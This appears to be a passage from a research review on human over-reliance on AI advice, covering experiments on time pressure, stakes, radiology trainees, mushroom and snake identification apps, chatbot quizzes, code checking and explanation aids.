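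In an experiment with 316 people, some had a timer on their screens throughout and others had none. Among those with a timer, people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster and accepted more wrong recommendations than the other groups. The researchers did not find this pattern among people without a timer. People who have to form their own answer first have already done much of the checking, so a deadline gives them less opportunity to skip it.

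In an earlier experiment with 159 people, only some rounds had timers. After participants had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same without the timers. People may therefore keep habits they form in a rush, though the experiment lasted only 20 minutes. In both experiments, participants who over-relied on the AI more in the first half also tended to do so in the second.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a smaller change in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Average reliance on the AI's advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the advice) to 1 (complete agreement). Participants' confidence in their estimates barely changed.

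Relying more on AI when time is short can be sensible if the AI is usually right and its errors do little harm, because the time saved may be worth more than the errors a check would catch. But in places such as emergency departments, time is short and errors can do great harm. If urgency makes the time spent on a check ten times as valuable and an error ten times as harmful, checking is worthwhile in the same cases as before. A hurried doctor who stops checking may be reacting to the obvious delay and overlooking the possible harm.

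### When more is at stake

If people follow the rule, they should check more and accept fewer errors as the stakes rise. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the stakes but kept the task the same, unlike the sick-bird and game-show scenarios about Merlin.

Fifty-two people looked at pictures of creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had an invented disease. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms. Participants diagnosed 40 creatures without help, then diagnosed the same ones with advice from an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. The low-stakes group was told the disease was mild and could earn a £1.50 bonus for accuracy. The high-stakes group was told it was life-threatening and could earn £4.50, but had to be more accurate to get the bonus.

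The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis when using the AI, but accepted more of its wrong advice and were no more accurate overall. Copying every AI answer would have made them right 70% of the time, but they had to exceed 75% to earn any bonus. They also had reason to be wary, since the AI had been wrong in 6 of 20 practice cases that came with the correct answers.

When people in the low-stakes group had first made a correct diagnosis and the AI then disagreed, those who took longer were more likely to keep their correct answer. In the high-stakes group, the paper's estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference in either direction, although Johnson describes this group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

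Johnson suggests that the creatures were so hard to diagnose that people could not confirm their own answers and deferred to the AI under pressure. This would explain why higher stakes reduced over-reliance in the mazes but increased it with the creatures. Extra effort can help people spot a route that goes through a wall, but it is little help if they can't tell whether a symptom is present. In the rule's terms, a larger *L* gives people a reason to work harder, but the work reveals little when *d* is low.

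A single small experiment is not conclusive. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnoses equally highly, so the bonus and the description of the disease may not have changed how much people cared. Paying for accuracy has not reliably made people more careful with chatbots either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), payment did not significantly change how AI advice affected whether people declined to answer.

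Stakes can also affect people's trust after an error. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups it made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. Other groups saw no mistakes.

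Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. It makes sense to respond to severity, because a severe mistake shows how much harm the system's errors can do. Responding to timing is harder to justify, because one error in 14 is the same evidence about accuracy wherever it falls, unless there is reason to think the system is getting worse.

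Early errors did more damage among the experienced participants in Nourani and colleagues' insect experiment, but those participants saw 21 errors in a row. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, people saw a single early mistake followed by 13 correct answers, which gave them more reason to forgive the mistake.

Freel and colleagues' experiment gives only weak evidence that people react more strongly to an AI's mistakes when the stakes are higher. They conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting, where a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. However, the two drops are not clearly different, and the setting had no significant effect overall. The experiment also measured trust ratings and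 gave nobody a chance to check an answer, although participants in both settings wrote that they would want a person to review the AI's decisions.

### Knowing better and following the AI anyway

The rule assumes that people who discover an error will act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports that trainee radiologists sometimes did not. The researchers gave 20 trainees written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half of the estimates each trainee saw were deliberately wrong. The trainees assigned each case a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

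When the AI's estimate was wrong, the trainees still chose the right category in 93 of 150 assessments, but in 19.4% of those 93 they followed the AI's mistake when recommending what to do. They often seem to have suspected a problem, since their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 2 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4 when it was right.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that the trainees were handing some of the responsibility to the AI, and that fear of missing a cancer may have led them to follow high risk estimates. Fear could explain unnecessary biopsies, but not the largest effect, in which following the AI made trainees less cautious. For cancers, the less advanced trainees recommended the right action 92% of the time when the AI's estimate was right, and 48% when it was too low. The more advanced trainees, who had all completed a period of training in breast imaging, did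 about equally well whether the AI was right or wrong.

The researchers also argue that treatment decisions are more vulnerable to AI errors than category decisions are. They report that trainees chose a wrong category but the right action in only 4.3% of assessments, which does not fit their own totals. When the AI was wrong, trainees recommended the right action 101 times, and they could have chosen the right category in at most 75 of those cases. They must therefore have chosen a wrong category in at least 26, which is 17% of the 150 assessments. The 19.4% figure still suggests that recognising a case correctly doesn't guarantee acting on it, but the comparison with 4.3% is unreliable.

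The experiment had no condition in which the trainees worked without AI, so some of them might have recommended the wrong action anyway. They also read descriptions rather than images, so they did not have to find anything in a scan, as they would in real practice before deciding what to do.

### Mushroom poisonings in France

Foraging errors can be fatal, and many people have limited knowledge of the domain. *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023), a report by the French food and health safety agency ANSES, covers 1,923 accidental mushroom poisonings that poison centres recorded from July to December 2022. For 660 meals of foraged mushrooms, the centres knew whether anyone had used a book, an app, another person or some other aid to identify the mushrooms. Nobody had used any aid for 494 of those meals (75%).

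The figure shows that the risk of death is not enough to make everybody check. The share of all foragers who skip such checks is probably below three-quarters, because poison centres hear about people who fall ill, and checking presumably prevents some illness. Most of the foragers whose intentions were known had been looking for familiar edible kinds, such as ceps and field mushrooms. Someone who feels sure they have picked a cep thinks that *p* is close to zero, and will see little reason to check however large the possible loss.

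Thirty of the poisoned people, from 19 meals, had used a smartphone app, compared with six in 2021. Some of the increase may reflect better records, because the poison centres introduced a detailed questionnaire in 2022. There were also more poisonings overall that year.

ANSES could compare the app's answer with an expert's for only three of the 19 meals. The app was wrong in two, mistaking poisonous mushrooms for edible ones. In the third, it correctly identified a species that is edible if well cooked. Experts examined photographs from five other meals and found poisonous species in three, including death caps, but did not know how the app had identified them. Experts did not identify the mushrooms from the other 11 meals. Thirty people fell ill after using an app, but ANSES confirmed that the app misidentified the mushrooms in only two meals.

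ANSES does not attribute any deaths to apps, although The Connexion's *Warning as 600 poisonings from wild mushrooms in France since July* (2023) suggests otherwise by reporting that apps were implicated in 30 poisonings "and in two cases people died". Two is the total number of deaths among all 1,923 poisonings. According to ANSES, both people died after confusing edible mushrooms with poisonous ones, but its report does not mention an app in either case. ANSES also had no photographs from which experts could identify the mushrooms. An app could have been involved, but there is no evidence that one was.

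The French figures can't show whether apps are more dangerous than other ways of checking, because they don't include how many people used each method safely. Pharmacists had identified the mushrooms for 31 of the meals that made people ill, and members of mushroom associations for 14. Correct identification also doesn't prevent every poisoning, because edible mushrooms can make people ill if they are spoiled or undercooked. When experts later identified the mushrooms from 377 meals, they found only edible species in 202.

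ANSES's *Mushroom picking* (2025) nevertheless tells foragers not to rely on recognition apps because of the high risk of misidentification. Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), the French government's current guidance, says not to eat mushrooms identified by an app alone, and reports that wrong answers from apps have contributed to some poisonings. It advises foragers with the slightest doubt to take their harvest to a pharmacist or mushroom association. This fits the example, in which a novice's own check leaves too much risk. The guidance also recommends photographing the harvest before cooking it, because a photo can help doctors choose the right treatment if someone is poisoned.

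Eating a small amount of a wild mushroom and waiting for symptoms is not a safe way to check it. Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues (2026), in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, explain that symptoms usually take eight to ten hours to appear after someone eats death caps or similar mushrooms. The patient may then seem to recover while the liver and kidneys continue to fail. They say that recognition apps vary in reliability and should not replace identification by an expert.

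### Snake identification apps

A person with a snakebite has even less opportunity to check an app's answer. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms* (Hosemann, Gries and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 tools for preventing or managing snakebites, 13 of which claimed to identify snakes with AI, and tested three of those 13 on 24 photographs of dangerous species.

| App | Correct species | Wrong venomous species | Called nonvenomous | No snake detected | No answer |
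|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI.Nature** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| **Snake ID** | 2 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| **Frog Identifier Reptile ID** | 13 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some errors could do more harm than others. Confusing one venomous snake with another could mislead a doctor about treatment, but the person bitten would still be told that the bite is dangerous. Calling a venomous snake nonvenomous could persuade someone not to go to hospital. Snake ID's accuracy was low, and it made this more dangerous mistake with 10 of the 24 photographs.

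The test was small, and the apps may have changed since the researchers collected their data in late 2024. Every photograph showed a dangerous snake, so the test could not measure how often the apps raise false alarms about harmless ones. Hosemann and colleagues note that studies have reported high accuracy for research systems trained on large sets of images. But none of the developers of the AI apps in the review disclosed how they had built or evaluated them, and one claimed that its app was more than 100% accurate. Users therefore had no good published figure for estimating *p*. Someone who has been bitten can avoid relying on the apps by seeking medical care at once.

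## Do the same patterns hold for chatbots and coding assistants?

A snake identification app answers one kind of question, and a user either knows snakes or doesn't. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so each user is an expert on a few of its answers and a novice on most. A nurse might catch a chatbot's mistake about a drug dose but miss one in its summary of a tenancy agreement.

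This also makes it harder to judge the chatbot as a whole, because the nurse can learn mainly from the medical answers. Suppose the chatbot is right 98% of the time about common drugs and 80% of the time about tenancy law. After a year, the nurse may have a good idea of how accurate it is about drugs but almost no idea how accurate it is about tenancy law, and will be tempted to assume that it is equally accurate on both.

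Text is also harder to check than a label on a picture. A Merlin user can compare the app's answer with a photograph, and a radiologist has the scan, but someone who asks a chatbot when a country first recognised internet access as a human right has to rely on memory or find another source. There is usually a lot to check, too. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

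Fluent wording also makes a chatbot's errors harder to spot. People who bluff about a subject often hesitate or misuse its vocabulary, but a chatbot's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied which AI-written explanations quiz players chose to believe. Players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, though these features were weak signs of a right answer. A language model's rating of how well each explanation addressed the question predicted accuracy much better, but it hardly predicted the players' choices.

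### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Someone who admits to not knowing an answer has a reason to look further. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit it when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a model trained on online text is likely to make up the answer. Their model was almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

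In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI. The other three experiments also varied payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

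| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third, no payment** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Third, payment** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Fourth, no payment** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Fourth, payment** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Fifth, no payment** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **Fifth, payment** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

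As well as filling in blanks, the AI displaced about two-thirds of the right answers that people would otherwise have given. Across the unpaid groups in the table, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Most of the people who would have answered correctly were probably unsure of themselves. In the third experiment, unpaid participants' average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Jones and colleagues likewise found that chatbots more easily misled people who had little confidence in a correct first answer.

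Payment helped a little. In the fourth experiment, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and gave more right answers. But they still rarely declined, which was expensive. Based on the figures in the table, a paid participant would have lost about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone with a one-in-four chance of remembering a detail has good reason to accept the answer of a system they believe is usually right. A newer model often would be right. The three that the researchers tried all failed on the hardest question but frequently got the others right.

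The experiments therefore can't show how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right, or whether answering would leave them worse off. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. Confidence would probably rise with a better model too, but the rise would more often be justified.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. People can check their answers to these puzzles without outside evidence, and, as with the mazes in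 Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, almost anyone can spot a wrong answer with a little effort.

In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one, whether or not they consulted it.

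Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. However, the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, although participants consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it affected only those puzzles, it lowered the number of right answers by about 27 per 100 consultations (14.3 divided by 0.528). People followed about 80 wrong answers per 100 consultations, so about 27 of these replaced a right answer, and the other 53 would probably have been wrong without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, which would look the same whether someone copied the chatbot or worked through the puzzle and made the same tempting mistake.

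Access to the chatbot helped on average, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who had it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. At these rates, access would improve accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. But access made people worse at judging how well they were doing. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, and confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

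In another experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because payment and feedback came together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback contributed, and the maze results suggest that payment can help when people are able to check.

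These experiments give little idea of how people check chatbots in daily life. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use other aids, and each person used the chatbot for a single session. The chatbot was wrong half the time, which is rare for ordinary chatbots on short puzzles. People might be less alert to rarer mistakes, but they would also have more reason to follow the advice. The experiments also didn't compare people with different levels of domain knowledge. In the first experiment, people who did well on a brief intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, and reasoning ability is probably the closest equivalent to domain knowledge for these puzzles.

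### Quiz players who know the subject

Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players, who had plenty of knowledge to check answers with. The players had competed for between one year and more than seven years. They formed nine teams and played 24 games alongside 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided on a final answer.

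The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI answer and 81.7% for the teams' final answers. Always picking the better of the two AI answers with hindsight would have scored only 77.6%. Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment combined their judgement with AI much less successfully. One possible reason is that quiz players can often recognise the right name as soon as they see it, while a probability of disease doesn't help a radiologist see anything new in an X-ray.

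Teams missed good advice more often than they followed bad advice. They failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of cases where their first answer was wrong (roughly 39 cases), and switched to a wrong one in 1.7% of cases where their first answer was right (roughly 11). About 20 of the 39 missed chances came from 31 cases in which one of the AI systems had given the same wrong answer as the team. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they cover 1,664 first answers, while the paper reports only 1,440 responses in total.

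Both rates cover all the teams together, so they don't show that the most skilled players were the ones who missed good advice. The evidence on skill is mixed. Gor and colleagues report that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill ones, with a gap of 8% compared with 22%. But a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Some strong teams ignored too much good advice, some weak teams followed too much bad advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. With only nine teams, one or two unusual ones could produce this pattern. Even the weakest players had competed before, so the comparison leaves out novices.

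Players' own knowledge was still the best guide when the AI systems disagreed. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose their answers. Of 307 revised answers in these cases, teams based about three-quarters on their own knowledge, and 91% of those were right. They based only about 11 answers on the AI systems' confidence scores, and about six of those were right. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of relying on knowledge, since players presumably did so when they had some and turned to the scores when they didn't.

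The players also learned which subjects the AI systems were good at. In a faster part of the game, an AI could answer by itself unless its team muted it. Teams muted AI systems up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the systems made more mistakes, and let them answer on literature and military history. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, although they usually muted later than was ideal. Players found out quickly whether an AI's answer had scored, whereas the nurse with the tenancy agreement may not find out whether the AI was right until a dispute arises, if at all.

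### When the AI sometimes gives no advice

If knowledgeable people ignore good advice, it may help to give them less of it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea experimentally in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They analysed data from 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants made each choice, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds.

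One group received advice on every decision. In the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" for two of the eight decisions. The researchers told this group that the AI would give recommendations when its input was likely to help, but they actually picked the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. The self-rated experts are the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest.

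| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes gave none |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect on self-rated experts differed significantly from the effect on everyone else, whose small decline could be due to chance. The missing advice seems to have kept the experts from losing interest. When their first choice was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later. For experts whose AI sometimes gave no advice, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

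Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that weighing repeated recommendations tires people who are confident in their own views. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, while everyone else reported the same effort in both groups. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort raised experts' acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the increase in acceptance remains unexplained.

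The result here depended on people's belief in their own expertise rather than the accuracy of their first choices, which is another reason not to treat self-ratings as a measure of domain knowledge. Because all the advice was sound, the experiment can't show whether self-rated experts who become more receptive to an AI would also accept more of its mistakes.

### Checking a chatbot on the web

Outside the laboratory, chatbot users can check answers against other sources. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, open a web search with a button, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is better evidence of checking than people's memories of it.

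People still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the particular answer. Some participants always checked and others never did. Both habits ignore differences between answers, so they are wasteful under the rule of weighing the benefit of each check against the effort it takes. But participants who didn't know the subjects may have had little besides their attitudes to guide them. Yazan and colleagues measured trust in chatbots after the questions, so using this chatbot may also have influenced the ratings.

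People who checked the chatbot's answer with another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. The researchers looked for questions on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was a species of mosquito. Someone who searched could easily find pages about mosquitoes and feel reassured. Web search should be more useful for questions with a clear answer that most sources agree on. People who turned to a second AI may also have differed from the others in ways that made them more accurate.

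Half the participants used a chatbot that added emojis and friendly remarks to the same content, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used the plain version. People who were more familiar with AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. This is some evidence that knowledge of AI can help people who lack domain knowledge, although participants rated their own familiarity.

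People may also accept answers that they know they can't verify. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, a small pilot without a control group, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT users four maths problems. On the hardest problem, the share of users who believed ChatGPT's answer was 13.8 percentage points higher than the share who thought they could prove it correct.

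### Running the code

People can test computer code by running it, even if they don't understand all of it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty collected 527 accounts from researchers who had recently used AI for a programming task, and 52.8% mentioned running the code to check it. The true figure is probably higher, because if someone wrote only that they had looked at a graph, O'Brien and colleagues counted that as inspecting a graph rather than running code, even though the code must have run to produce it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

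Running code requires less domain knowledge than reading it because the computer does part of the checking. It stops at a misspelled command, a missing file or an impossible operation, and usually displays an error message. But code can run without an error and still calculate the wrong thing.

Suppose a researcher asks an AI for a script to average 100 temperature readings. Ninety-five of them are 20°C and five are missing, but the script includes the missing ones in the average. If the data file marks missing readings as −999, the result is about −31°C, and almost anyone will notice the error. If the file marks them as 0, the result is 19°C. The script runs without an error message in both cases. To catch the second error, the researcher has to know roughly what the average should be, or know that the zeros are not real readings.

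Scientists are often in the second position. O'Brien and colleagues point out that scientists write programs to explore new data or simulate things nobody can observe directly, so they don't know in advance what the right result looks like. Mistakes in code have forced researchers to retract published findings in healthcare and public policy. After running code, it is natural to look over the results by eye. In some earlier studies this exposed errors, but in others it made people overconfident in wrong results.

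An automated test is a stronger check. The programmer runs the code on a small example whose answer they have already worked out, and the computer compares the code's output with that answer. A test on three readings, one of them missing, would expose the faulty temperature script. However, thinking to include a missing reading again takes knowledge of the data.

The checks that researchers reported varied little with their programming experience, but their confidence varied more. Less experienced programmers were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task than in their own, while experienced programmers were more confident in their own. How sure people felt about their evaluation was related to their confidence in the AI and in themselves, but not reliably to how they had checked the code, so someone who had only seen the code run could feel as certain as someone who had tested it.

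O'Brien and colleagues could not tell from the accounts whether the code was correct, so they could not say whether experienced programmers caught more errors. Two people who both say they ran the code and looked at the output may have noticed very different things. O'Brien and colleagues collected the accounts in the summer of 2025, and some AI systems can now run and revise their own code. A user learns less from seeing such code run, because the AI has already removed many of the mistakes that would make it crash. The remaining mistakes are more likely to resemble the average of 19°C.

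## Which aids help people without domain knowledge to check?

When an AI-written script crashes, the person running it can tell that something is wrong without understanding the code. Few other AI outputs give such a clear signal, so designers add aids such as pictures to compare, marks on an image, written reasons, source documents and confidence figures. Some systems make users give their own answer before they see the AI's, and some websites let other people check the output. Each aid replaces part of the domain knowledge needed for a check, and the user still has to supply the rest.

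### Pictures of similar mushrooms

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) tested several aids in three experiments about an imaginary mushroom hunt. They showed 410 online participants photographs of mushrooms with the output of a fictional app called Forestly. Participants decided whether each mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it for a stew. The predictions came from a real image classifier, and the researchers chose photographs so that some predictions were right and some wrong. Every species had a known lookalike.

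Forestly listed the most likely species, with a percentage for each and whether it was edible. As explanations, half the participants also saw the photographs that the classifier treated as most similar to the mushroom, and a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the prediction. Half of the participants who saw these explanations, and half of those who didn't, also got a short lesson on how the AI worked.

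People who saw the explanations made more correct decisions and trusted the app more appropriately. The lesson had no detectable effect. Similarly, knowledge of AI did not clearly make up for a lack of bird knowledge or medical skill.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) report repeating their comparison of app versions at an art festival in Linz, Austria. Visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest and scanned codes on model mushrooms to see the app's answers on a tablet. Among the 328 visitors whose data the researchers used, those who had the explanations again made better decisions. This time, the explanations made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the app, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit.

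*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the researchers' own account of the project, reports that most visitors who were given the explanations said they had looked mainly at the similar photographs. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues therefore tested the explanations separately on 501 online participants in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024). One group saw similar photographs, another saw heatmaps, a third saw heatmaps linked to named features of mushrooms, and the rest saw no explanation. Similar photographs improved decisions the most. Plain heatmaps helped less than one would expect from their popularity among researchers.

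Similar photographs let people check an identification without already knowing what the species looks like. Someone who has never seen a parasol mushroom can compare their find with several pictures of one, and may notice that the stem doesn't match. But, as with the examples in Merlin, a beginner may not know which differences matter, and may dismiss an important one as natural variation.

While preparing the third experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, where everything seemed to fit, and concerning ones, where something looked off. Explanations seemed to help most when a reassuring one came with a right prediction or a concerning one with a wrong prediction. Users can't count on that match, because pictures of a lookalike can reassure them about a wrong name, just as Merlin's reference recordings can. The project account mentions only two test mushrooms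 with both a wrong prediction and concerning similar photographs. The group that saw the photographs did much better on those two, but two mushrooms are weak evidence that similar photographs expose errors in general.

### Why mushroom knowledge made no detectable difference

Participants in the first experiment also took a test of mushroom knowledge. The researchers had written it with mycologists, and its questions ranged from easy to very hard. Surprisingly, participants' scores had no detectable effect on how well they did with the app.

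With 410 people, a simple analysis has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and would almost certainly detect one of 0.2. So a strong relationship between test scores and performance seems unlikely, at least among people like these participants.

One likely reason is that Forestly already supplied some of the knowledge by showing everyone whether each suggested species was edible. Knowing that parasols are good to eat therefore gave a participant no advantage. Participants still had to decide whether the mushroom in the photograph was a parasol, which is hard for anyone to do from a single photograph when the species has a lookalike. Mushroom hunters also use smell and texture, but participants who knew how a species should smell could not use that knowledge. The bumblebee experts who did no better than beginners on field-guide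 drawings were in much the same position.

The participants may also have known too little for the differences between them to matter. The team recruited from the general public and did not expect prior knowledge of mushrooms. If knowledge helps only once a person can reliably tell lookalikes apart, comparing beginners with slightly better-informed beginners will not show an effect. Alternatively, the test may have measured knowledge of facts about mushrooms more than the ability to recognise them.

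The experiment can't separate these explanations. Giving the same photographs to experienced mycologists would show whether the pictures contained enough information, and hiding the edibility of each species would show how much the app had reduced the advantage of knowing about mushrooms. Until someone runs these tests, the result is weak evidence that a knowledgeable forager with the mushroom in hand is no safer than a novice.

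### Marks that show where to look

Unlike reference pictures, marks on a medical image show the doctor where to look. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the design of their earlier chest X-ray experiment but made all the advice correct. Radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine received a suggested diagnosis, with or without a mark showing where the condition was visible. The analysis covers 222 doctors and six cases.

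Marks improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency doctors by 5.66% and that of the radiologists by 3.41%, though the radiologists' gain could be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists benefited considerably, and with marks they did about as well as the radiologists. But this is not strong evidence that marks help non-specialists *more*, because the two gains are close and the researchers did not test the difference between them in their main statistical model. Marks also seem to have helped the radiologists substantially on the hardest case.

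Because the advice was always right, any aid that made doctors more willing to accept it would have raised their accuracy. Suppose marks lead doctors to accept 6 more suggestions in every 100, whether or not the suggestions are right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then over 1,000 cases the doctors will accept 54 more right diagnoses and 6 more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy will rise, but so will their over-reliance, and an experiment with only correct advice would show only the rise in accuracy.

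A mark on an image shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to interpret what is there. In the aneurysm study, the software's marks on harmless blood vessels misled trainees, while specialists dismissed them. Experts' ability to interpret what they see may also be why explanations worked well for them in *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024). Factory workers who saw explanations had a median error rate one-fifth as high as those who saw only the AI's predictions, and radiologists looking for lung lesions also did better with explanations. An experienced inspector can see whether a highlighted spot is a defect, but a novice may learn only that the AI classified it as one.

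Merlin users liked explanations that describe parts of the bird. Kim and colleagues showed their 20 participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation that the app might offer:

- heatmaps
- examples of similar pictures
- concepts, meaning named features that support the identification
- prototypes, which match parts of the user's bird to typical parts of the suggested species

Participants preferred explanations based on concepts and prototypes, which they found closest to the way people explain an identification. They hoped to use explanations to decide when to trust Merlin, take better photographs, and learn to identify birds without it. An explanation that teaches beginners which features matter could help them check later answers.

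These are preferences, though, and the participants never used the explanations to catch an error. Humer and colleagues' mushroom experiment did measure performance, and participants did better with plain similar photographs than with heatmaps with named features. Part-based explanations would probably work best for people who can already find the parts, such as the eyebrow stripe on a warbler.

### Reasons or evidence?

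A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to follow than a heatmap but can make a wrong answer sound right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made people more willing to accept complex answers. It also compared explanations with passages selected from the source documents.

The documents were three articles about protecting threatened animals. An AI extracted five pieces of information from each, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers then replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so about 30% were wrong. For example, one article described a study that used motion-activated cameras, and the false answer was drones with thermal cameras. The researchers chose specialised topics that participants were unlikely to know, so this is a good test of checking without domain knowledge.

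Some participants had the whole article, and some had a language model's explanation of the answer. Others had the three paragraphs that an ordinary search method selected as the best match for the answer's wording.

People with the three paragraphs judged the answers faster than people with the whole article, and about as accurately. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more wrong answers. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer it was given, so these explanations were more one-sided than those of a system told to look for problems. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations in.

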